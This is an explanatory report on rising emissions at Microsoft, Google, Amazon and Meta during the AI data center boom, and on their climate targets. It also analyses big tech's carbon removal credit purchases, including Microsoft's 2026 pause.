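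The two causes contributed about equally. Capital goods emissions rose by 2.8 million tonnes, or 44 percent, and electricity emissions under the contract method rose by 2.4 million. Together these increases exceed the overall rise because emissions fell in other categories, such as customers' use of Microsoft's products.

Microsoft's contract figure for electricity emissions rose 945 percent, while its electricity use rose 24 percent and its electricity emissions under the grid method rose 21 percent. If Microsoft had kept buying enough certificates to hold the contract figure at its previous level, its headline total would have risen about 10 percent instead of 25, so the larger increase is partly the result of stricter accounting.

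The certificates represent megawatt-hours of renewable electricity, not tonnes of carbon dioxide, although *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) calls them a type of carbon credit.

Microsoft also says that it matched 100 percent of its electricity use with renewable energy, which is hard to reconcile with its 2.7 million tonnes of electricity emissions. One reason for the difference is that the 100 percent includes the renewable share of ordinary grid power. Another is location, since three-quarters of the emissions were in Asia.

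#### Google

News reports generally put Google's increase at 18 percent. That figure appears to refer to what Google calls its "ambition-based" emissions, about 14 million tonnes, which exclude some purchases the company considers peripheral, such as food for its offices. The Verge found a full total of 15.2 million tonnes for 2024 in an appendix to Google's previous report. The full total for 2025 was about 24 percent higher, though Google may have since revised the 2024 figure.

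Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Its combined scope 1 and 2 emissions still fell 2 percent under the contract-based method, so the growth in its emissions came from its supply chain.

Google is the only one of the four with a separate figure for data center construction, which was about 2.3 million tonnes in 2025, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. That is about a quarter of its capital goods emissions and 12 percent of its full total. Servers and networking equipment probably account for most of the remaining capital goods emissions. If the same share held at Microsoft and Meta, data center construction would have caused a little over 2 million tonnes at each company.

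#### Amazon

Amazon reports that supply chain emissions made up 76 percent of its total and rose 20 percent in 2025. These include emissions from building data centers and warehouses, from deliveries by other companies, and from manufacturing Amazon's own products. Emissions from purchased electricity were only 5 percent of the total but rose 34 percent. Amazon's overall emissions rose the least of the four companies', probably because data centers are a smaller part of its business.

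Amazon doesn't disclose its annual electricity use, according to S&P Global analysts Lenoir and Wilson (2026), so outsiders can't readily estimate its emissions under the grid method.

Lower-carbon building materials have made little difference so far. Amazon used them in 61 building projects in 2025 and estimates that this avoided 195,000 tonnes of emissions, or about 0.3 percent of its supply chain total.

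#### Meta

Meta's 45 percent increase was the largest, and data centers explain most of it. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the company's capital goods emissions rose 58 percent. They were 5.5 million tonnes in 2024 (Meta, 2025), so they grew by about 3.2 million tonnes, out of a company-wide increase of 3.7 million.

Meta's electricity use rose 35 percent, but this hardly affects its headline emissions total because the company matches all of it with clean power purchases. Meta's *2025 Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) explains that the company also applies certificates to the electricity used during data center construction. This lowers its scope 3 figure too.

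#### How reliable the construction figures are

Companies can read electricity use from a meter, but they have to estimate most embodied emissions. One method multiplies the amount spent on a product by the average emissions per dollar in the industry that makes it. Companies correct for general inflation, but when construction costs rise faster, the estimate can rise even if the building contains no more steel.

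Google used supplier data for only about 7 percent of its capital goods emissions, while Microsoft used it for 78 percent, so Microsoft's figure is probably more specific to what it bought. Because methods differ this much, a small gap between two companies' reported construction emissions is weak evidence that one emitted more than the other.

### Climate targets

All four companies set their main targets before the AI boom, and their emissions have risen a great deal since:

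| Company | Main target | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | up 58% since 2019 |
| Google | Halve emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 | up nearly 50% by 2024, then 18% in 2025 |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | scope 3 up more than 105% since 2021 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | up 58% since 2020 |

Net zero means cutting emissions and balancing whatever remains, usually by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Carbon negative means removing more than the company emits.

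Meta is the only one of the four to say publicly that it may change its deadline. It still lists net zero in 2030 as a goal on its website, but wrote in its November 2026 report that it is "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones". The review includes the 2030 date. Meta has also promised to keep scope 3 emissions in 2031 no higher than in 2021, which would now mean cutting them by more than half.

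Google has kept its numerical target and its goal of running on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, according to ESG Dive. Webber writes that Google was confident of its 2030 goals six years ago but now calls them a "moonshot".

Amazon has kept its 2040 deadline but added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity. *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Kara Hurst, the company's sustainability chief, expects data center construction to keep raising its emissions for years. A 2040 deadline leaves room for those increases, unlike a 2030 deadline.

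Microsoft has not formally changed its target since January 2020. It plans to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions to near zero and scope 3 emissions by more than half from 2020 levels, and to remove the rest. It also aims to remove, by 2050, as much carbon dioxide as it has emitted directly and through its electricity use since its founding in 1975.

Microsoft executives have been less consistent about whether the company will meet its 2030 climate goal. In March 2026 its president, Brad Smith, told the Associated Press he was confident it would. In July its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to say directly whether Microsoft was on track, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. Day reports that executives had considered shelving a separate target to match electricity use with renewable power hour by hour.

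Microsoft's scope 3 emissions, measured by its own criteria, were 41 percent higher in its 2025 fiscal year than in 2020. To reach half the 2020 level, the company would have to cut them by about 65 percent in five years while still building data centers. Even then, it would have about 6 million tonnes of emissions a year left to remove.

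## Technology companies' purchases of carbon credits

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft bought 68.4 million carbon credits in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2024, according to figures that the carbon credit platform Ceezer compiled for CNBC. Most of these purchases were probably contracts for carbon dioxide that projects will remove from the air over the next ten to thirty years. Microsoft accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total, but in April 2026 it began telling sellers that it was pausing new purchases.

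### How a credit works

Suppose a plant makes biochar, a charcoal-like material, by heating plant waste. The plants took carbon dioxide from the air as they grew, and turning them into biochar stops most of that carbon from escaping again as they rot. The owner can sell credits for the carbon it stores:

1. **Measurement.** The owner weighs the biochar, tests how much carbon it contains, and subtracts the emissions from running the plant.
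2. **Issue.** An outside auditor checks the figures, and a registry issues one numbered credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide.
3. **Sale and delivery.** The owner transfers the credits to the buyer's account at the registry. The two may have agreed on the sale years earlier, before the plant existed.
4. **Retirement.** The buyer permanently cancels the credits so that nobody can resell them or use them again. It can then count them against its own emissions.

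Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a similar rule, under which the company counted only certified credits that sellers had delivered and it had retired. Microsoft also bought some uncertified tonnes to help the market develop. In its 2024 fiscal year, it signed contracts for 21.9 million removal credits, about 37 times the 595,922 credits it applied to its emissions.

#### Avoidance, removal and durability

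An avoidance credit might pay a landowner to leave a forest standing, while a removal credit might pay for planting a new one. Removal credits cost much more, and buyers tend to see them as higher quality, according to *Carbon-Removal Firms Have One Very Big Backer. That’s a Problem*.

One reason is that an avoidance credit depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the payment. Another is that net zero targets usually depend on removals, and paying a landowner not to cut down trees doesn't remove the company's own carbon dioxide from the air.

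Removals also differ in how long the carbon is likely to stay out of the air:

| Method | Where the carbon goes | How durable the storage is |
|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | Wood and soil | Less durable, because fire, disease or logging can release it |
| Changing farming practices | Soil | Less durable, because later plowing can release it |
| Biochar | A charcoal-like solid, often spread on fields | More durable |
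| Enhanced rock weathering | Minerals formed when crushed rock reacts with carbon dioxide | More durable |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | Underground, after a plant burns wood or waste and captures the gas | More durable |
| Direct air capture | Usually underground, after machines filter the gas from the air | More durable |

Most of Microsoft's carbon credits come from bioenergy with carbon capture and from planting forests. The company buys only small trial amounts from less proven methods, such as direct air capture and rock weathering.

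### What Ceezer counted

Ceezer's totals for the four companies look very different beside the number of removal credits that Microsoft alone reported signing for:

| Year | Ceezer, all four companies | Microsoft alone, fiscal year ending in June |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,200 | 1.4 million |
| 2023 | 11.9 million | 5.0 million |
| 2024 | 24.4 million | 21.9 million |
| 2025 | 68.4 million | more than 45 million |

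Reports of the CNBC story describe these credits differently. Sim calls the 2022 and 2023 purchases "permanent carbon removal", and *AI vs. Climate Reality* uses similar words but adds that the companies' portfolios include forestry and soil carbon. TechRadar's *Energy hungry Big Tech turn to carbon credits to fuel data centers* refers only to carbon credits. None explains how Ceezer made its count.

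The credits can't all have been permanent removals, because the market for those was too small. Lukas May of the carbon registry Isometric told Reuters that buyers worldwide bought 8 million tonnes of durable removal in 2024 and 25 million in 2025 up to mid-November (Reuters' *Big Tech-led demand for carbon removal credits fuels supply crunch* (2025)). Ceezer's totals for four companies alone are nearly three times as high.

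Ceezer may have counted removals of every kind, including forests. *Carbon Removal Market Review 2025* (2026), by the direct air capture company Climeworks, puts the whole removal market at 30 million tonnes in 2024 and 64 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below Ceezer's 68.4 million, so Ceezer may also have included some avoidance credits. But *AI vs. Climate Reality* gives a larger market total of 78 million credits under long-term contracts signed in 2025, which could include 68.4 million removals.

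Ceezer appears to have counted contracts when companies signed them. Registries had issued fewer than 1 million durable removal credits by November 2025, according to Reuters, so the companies could not have received tens of millions of them. Forest projects also deliver credits, but 96 percent of the removals Microsoft bought in 2025 were under long-term contracts, according to the *Sustainable Energy in America 2026 Factbook*, as quoted on longform.social.

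TechRadar also reports that Microsoft's credit purchases rose 247 percent in fiscal 2023 and 337 percent in fiscal 2024. Those figures match the increases in credits under contract in Microsoft's fact sheet, a total that includes credits due in later years.

#### The 2022 figure

The roughly 839-fold increase in purchases that Sim reports between 2022 and 2023 is almost certainly not real. Microsoft alone signed for 1.4 million removal credits in fiscal 2022, about 100 times as many as Ceezer found for all four companies in 2022. The different year-ends can't explain the gap, because Microsoft also signed for 1.4 million in fiscal 2021 and 5.0 million in fiscal 2023.

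Ceezer may have counted only the most durable removals in 2022 or lacked data on many early contracts. Either way, 14,200 is a poor starting point for measuring growth. Microsoft's own figures still show very fast growth, with an increase of about 3.5 times between fiscal 2022 and 2023 and about 31 times between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

#### Microsoft's share

The *Factbook* puts Microsoft's 2025 purchases at 52 million removal credits, or 76 percent of Ceezer's total. That would leave about 16 million for Amazon, Google and Meta combined.

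The true number of removals the other three bought could be much lower, because the *Factbook* also says that Microsoft made 93 percent of all removal purchases that year, which leaves about 4 million for all other buyers. ESG Dive puts Microsoft's share at 87 percent, evidently because it counts different contracts.

It is therefore hard to tell whether the other three companies bought more in 2025 than in 2024. Snow (2026), in *Microsoft's carbon retreat*, writes that "the rest of Big Tech bought more last year" and cites the 68.4 million, but that total includes Microsoft. Subtracting Microsoft's purchases from the 2024 total doesn't give a usable figure for the other three, because half of its fiscal 2024 contracts plus half of its fiscal 2025 contracts, a rough estimate for calendar 2024, come to about 33 million, more than Ceezer found for all four companies.

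Microsoft buys so many credits that a few of its contracts can determine the total for a year. Microsoft says one agreement with Rubicon Carbon covers up to 18 million tonnes of forest credits. That would be up to 40 percent of the credits Microsoft signed for in fiscal 2025.

### Why contracts don't cancel a year's emissions

A company can't subtract the credits it signed for in a year from that year's emissions, because projects will deliver most of them much later. Two of Microsoft's contracts show how large the difference is. One is for at least 1.24 million tonnes of biochar removal by the Bolivian company Exomad Green, which Carbonfuture, a company that tracks removals, helped to arrange. The other is for 3.5 million credits from Re.green, a Brazilian company that restores forests on farmland, according to The Strawman's *Can Microsoft Plant Its Way to Net Zero?*

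| Contract | Credits counted at signing | Length | Average delivery per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomad Green, biochar | 1.24 million | 10 years | 124,000 |
| Re.green, forests | 3.5 million | 25 years | 140,000 |
| Both | 4.74 million | – | 264,000 |

Suppose a company with emissions of 20.3 million tonnes a year, the same as Microsoft's in fiscal 2025, signed both contracts in one year. Subtracting all 4.74 million credits would give net emissions of about 15.6 million tonnes. But if the projects delivered nothing that year, its net emissions would still be 20.3 million tonnes. While both contracts were running, its net emissions would average about 20.0 million tonnes a year.

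Deliveries are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Microsoft says technology-based projects commonly start operating three or four years after the developer decides to build them. Trees begin to store carbon immediately, but they typically take four to six years to absorb much of it, even in good conditions.

In fiscal 2025, Microsoft signed contracts for 45 million tonnes of carbon credits. It expects the projects to deliver them over three decades, an average of 1.5 million tonnes a year, or about 7 percent of its fiscal 2025 emissions.

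Quartz (2026) incorrectly reported that removal credits had reduced Microsoft's fiscal 2025 emissions from 34 million tonnes to 20 million. The 20 million is the company's total before any credits. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying credits from existing projects, which it had used to call itself carbon neutral each year, and it no longer uses them in its accounts. The 34 million may come from a chart in Microsoft's sustainability report of its estimated emissions without measures such as buying renewable energy.

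### Prices and the shortage of 2025

Prices vary widely with the method. Bush (2025) reports prices in the second quarter of 2025 ranging from $150 a tonne for biochar to $1,800 for direct air capture. The Re.green contract was probably worth about $200 million, or $57 per credit. The long-term contracts signed across the market in 2025 covered 78 million credits and were worth $13.7 billion, an average of about $176 per credit.

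At those prices, removing 20.3 million tonnes would cost:

| Credits used | Price per tonne | Cost of removing 20.3 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Forest planting | $57 | $1.2 billion |
| Biochar | $150 | $3.0 billion |
| Direct air capture | $1,800 | $36.5 billion |

No seller could deliver that much at once by either of the more expensive methods, but the table shows why forests would attract a large buyer. Microsoft first bought mostly engineered removals and has more recently moved toward reforestation, according to longform.social. In January 2026 it signed a 12-year deal, worth up to $228 million according to Snow, for credits from regenerative farming.

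In November 2025, Reuters described a shortage of good removal credits. Heavy buying by Microsoft, Google and others made them nearly four times as expensive as forest preservation credits in 2024. On Patch, a platform where companies buy credits, biochar made up a third of requests but less than 20 percent of sales. Reforestation accounted for 25 percent of requests and 12 percent of sales.

The shortage was in credits that buyers could use right away. Developers were signing contracts for future credits in record numbers, because a signed contract helps them borrow the money to build. Those contracts may have tightened supply for smaller buyers by reserving years of a project's output. Microsoft told Reuters that its contracts added new supply and left room for other companies.

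Some companies started producing their own credits. Pure Data Centres Group, whose clients include large technology companies, planned to spend £24 million on a biochar project in Wiltshire, England. Its chief executive, Dawn Childs, said the company had found it very difficult to get a reliable, high-quality product. The site should eventually remove 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would make it the largest biochar project in the UK. Removing as much as Microsoft emits would take more than two thousand sites of that size.

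### Microsoft's pause in 2026

Buyers signed for 2.3 million tonnes of durable carbon removal in the first quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier, according to Decarbonfuse's *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026*. A single Microsoft contract accounted for 1 million tonnes of that.

On 10 April the climate news site Heatmap reported that Microsoft was telling suppliers it would pause future purchases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) gave a similar account the next day, citing two people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation.

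Microsoft's sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, responded by telling ESG Dive on 13 April that the program "has not ended", but the company declined to say whether it had changed the pace or volume of its purchases. S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026) reports that a day later Microsoft said it had adjusted the pace as part of a "disciplined approach", and that Nakagawa denied its ambition had shrunk.

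Microsoft kept buying credits, but on a much smaller scale. In June it agreed to buy almost 37,000 tonnes of rock weathering credits from the Indian company Alt Carbon (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). In July Nakagawa played down reports of a pause (Trellis, *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*). By August, the company's purchases were 80 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026).

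#### Possible reasons

One of Bloomberg's sources said that Microsoft employees had cited financial considerations. But Loupia reports that the company spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June 2026.

Canceling removal contracts would save very little by comparison. Under a long-term contract, the buyer usually pays when the seller delivers. Even if Microsoft had signed every removal contract made in 2025, worth $13.7 billion in total, it would pay an average of less than $1.4 billion a year over a decade. Pausing new contracts would save even less in 2026, because many of the projects would not have delivered anything yet. Money could still have been the reason if Microsoft was reviewing every optional expense, or wanted to avoid new commitments that would last into the 2040s.

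Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft’s plan to pause carbon removal purchases* suggests that Microsoft may already have enough credits. The company has agreed to buy more than 80 million since 2020, according to longform.social. If it cuts its emissions as planned, it will have about 6 million tonnes a year left to remove from 2030. At that rate, 80 million credits would last 13 years, compared with only four years at its fiscal 2025 emissions.

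The timing of deliveries weakens this explanation. If projects delivered the 80 million credits evenly over 20 years, Microsoft would receive 4 million a year, which is less than it needs even if it meets its target for cutting emissions. Some projects will probably also fail. The company may have enough credits to reach its goal in 2030 if many deliveries come early, but it will probably need to buy more to keep meeting it.

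#### The effect on sellers

According to Snow, Microsoft accounts for nearly $12 billion of the roughly $15 billion ever spent on carbon removal. Hundreds of startups have raised money based on that demand, and many weren't sure whether their contracts with Microsoft still stood. At least one developer was advised to check its contract terms so that it could resist any attempt to cancel.

The pause is most dangerous for developers that have not yet built anything. Lenders may want a signed contract with a reliable buyer before they finance a plant, and few buyers can offer contracts as large as Microsoft's. Developers already delivering credits are less exposed to the pause. Rink (2026), of the market tracker CDR.fyi, found that buyers other than Microsoft and the corporate buying group Frontier had signed for only 17 percent of durable removals but had received 90 percent of deliveries.

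Other buyers have since made large commitments. In June a coalition including Google, Anthropic and Salesforce pledged nearly $1 billion for future removal credits (Hale, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*, 2026). In September Google signed its largest carbon deal so far, with the rock weathering company Terradot (The Business Index, *Google's Carbon Deal Reveals Big Tech's AI Emissions Problem*, 2026). The deal also includes methane credits.

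These commitments fill only part of the gap. At the 2025 average of $176 per credit, $1 billion would buy fewer than 6 million credits, about a ninth of what Microsoft agreed to buy that year.

### Disputes over what credits achieve

Critics of carbon credits say that companies buy them instead of cutting their own emissions, and that many credits represent less carbon than claimed.

#### Overstated credits

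Overstatement is easiest to see in a forest preservation project. Suppose an owner says that without payment, loggers would clear 1,000 hectares, and a registry issues 300 credits for each hectare left standing, or 300,000 in total. If loggers would have cleared only 200 hectares, the project avoided 60,000 tonnes of emissions, and four out of five credits represent no avoided emissions. The owner profits from a high estimate and usually knows more about the land than the buyer does.

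Snow writes that many older credits drew criticism for measuring emissions cuts "that may never have happened", and that Apple and Delta have faced lawsuits over environmental claims that relied on offsets. A lawsuit alone doesn't show that the credits were bad. Most of the criticism of older credits concerns avoidance credits, while Microsoft's contracts are for removals.

Removals have some of the same problems. Trees might have grown back on abandoned pasture without payment. Microsoft also buys credits for better forest management and soil carbon, where measuring the result requires an estimate of what would have happened to the land otherwise. Results can also be difficult to measure for new, technical methods. In 2025 Fortune reported on scientists' doubts about an ocean technology startup that had sold 200,000 credits.

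Microsoft publishes criteria for the removals it buys and says it has carried out detailed checks on roughly 200 projects. Those checks should screen out some weak projects, but they mostly take place before the removals do, so they provide evidence about a project's design, not its results. It is too early to say how well most of the 68.4 million credits will perform because the projects have delivered few of them.

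The more immediate risk is that many credits will never exist. Companies have built only 20 percent of the capacity they planned for newer removal methods in recent years, according to the State of CDR (2026), a report by an international group of researchers. If Microsoft's engineered projects did no better, most of their credits would never be delivered. They might do better than average, since Microsoft's contracts make it easier for developers to raise money.

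#### Credits instead of cuts

A company that can buy credits cheaply has less reason to pay for low-carbon concrete or cleaner electricity. Snow writes that some critics see credits as "paid absolution."

Microsoft's carbon credit purchases barely appear in its emissions accounts. The credits it applied in fiscal 2024 equaled less than 4 percent of its emissions, and it has applied none since. Each data center it builds adds to its reported total, regardless of how many carbon removal contracts it signs.

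Credits could still affect the company's decisions, because executives who expect a large supply by 2030 may feel less pressure to cut emissions now. Outsiders can't measure that effect, since they don't know what the company would have done without the contracts. The rules are getting stricter. A code from the Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative lets companies use a limited number of high-quality credits for supply chain emissions if they disclose the details.

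#### The case for buying early

Microsoft argues that its purchases matter mainly because they help create an industry. Its long contracts follow the approach that helped wind and solar power grow, in which a reliable buyer commits to buying the output for years and the developer borrows against that commitment. Some emissions will be very hard to eliminate, so the world will need carbon removal, and companies have to start building plants well before they are needed on a large scale.

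Independent researchers support part of this argument. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* that voluntary purchases help finance removal projects and that the market has grown strongly but is still small.

Early purchases have not yet produced much removal. Worldwide capacity for newer removal methods will reach about 8 million tonnes a year in 2030, counting plants under construction, according to the State of CDR. That equals about 40 percent of Microsoft's emissions in fiscal 2025. MSCI, a financial data company, projects that corporate demand for removal credits of all kinds could pass 150 million tonnes a year by 2030. Unless developers build much faster, forests and soil, which hold carbon less securely, will have to meet most of that demand.

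The 2026 pause also exposed a weakness in the argument. Carbon removal has few natural customers, so an industry built on one company's contracts can shrink when that company changes its plans. Wind and solar developers, by contrast, could sell electricity to many customers, and governments often guaranteed them a price.

### Whether AI caused the surge

AI adds to technology companies' emissions, and Reuters described AI as a main source of demand for removal credits. AI may also have made credits easier to afford. Brennan Spellacy, Patch's chief executive, told Reuters that AI was driving profits and that companies were investing some of those profits in credits.

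Microsoft's demand for carbon removal credits began before the AI boom. In January 2020, it announced its plan to become carbon negative, and in fiscal 2021 it signed contracts for 1.4 million credits, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *AI vs. Climate Reality*, the company has not explicitly linked its purchases to AI.

Microsoft's purchases of carbon credits grew much faster than its emissions between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Its emissions rose by about half, while the number of credits it agreed to buy each year rose about 31-fold.

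Microsoft's move to longer contracts explains some of the difference. The company describes 2025 as its third year of signing long-term removal contracts. A company that needs 100,000 credits a year adds 100,000 to each year's total if it buys them annually, but adds 1.5 million to a single year's total if it signs a 15-year contract. A company with a 2030 target would also sign more contracts in the mid-2020s, because projects take years to deliver credits.

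Microsoft's climate policy appears to have driven the growth in carbon credit purchases more than AI emissions did. Microsoft made at least three-quarters of the four companies' purchases in 2025, even though Amazon, Google and Meta were also building data centers rapidly and Meta's emissions grew faster than Microsoft's.

Spending on AI may have started to reduce credit purchases. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $237 billion in 2024 to $200 billion in 2025. In the summer of 2026, data center construction in the United States was growing faster than at any other time that year, and Microsoft was agreeing to buy 80 percent fewer carbon removal credits than a year earlier.
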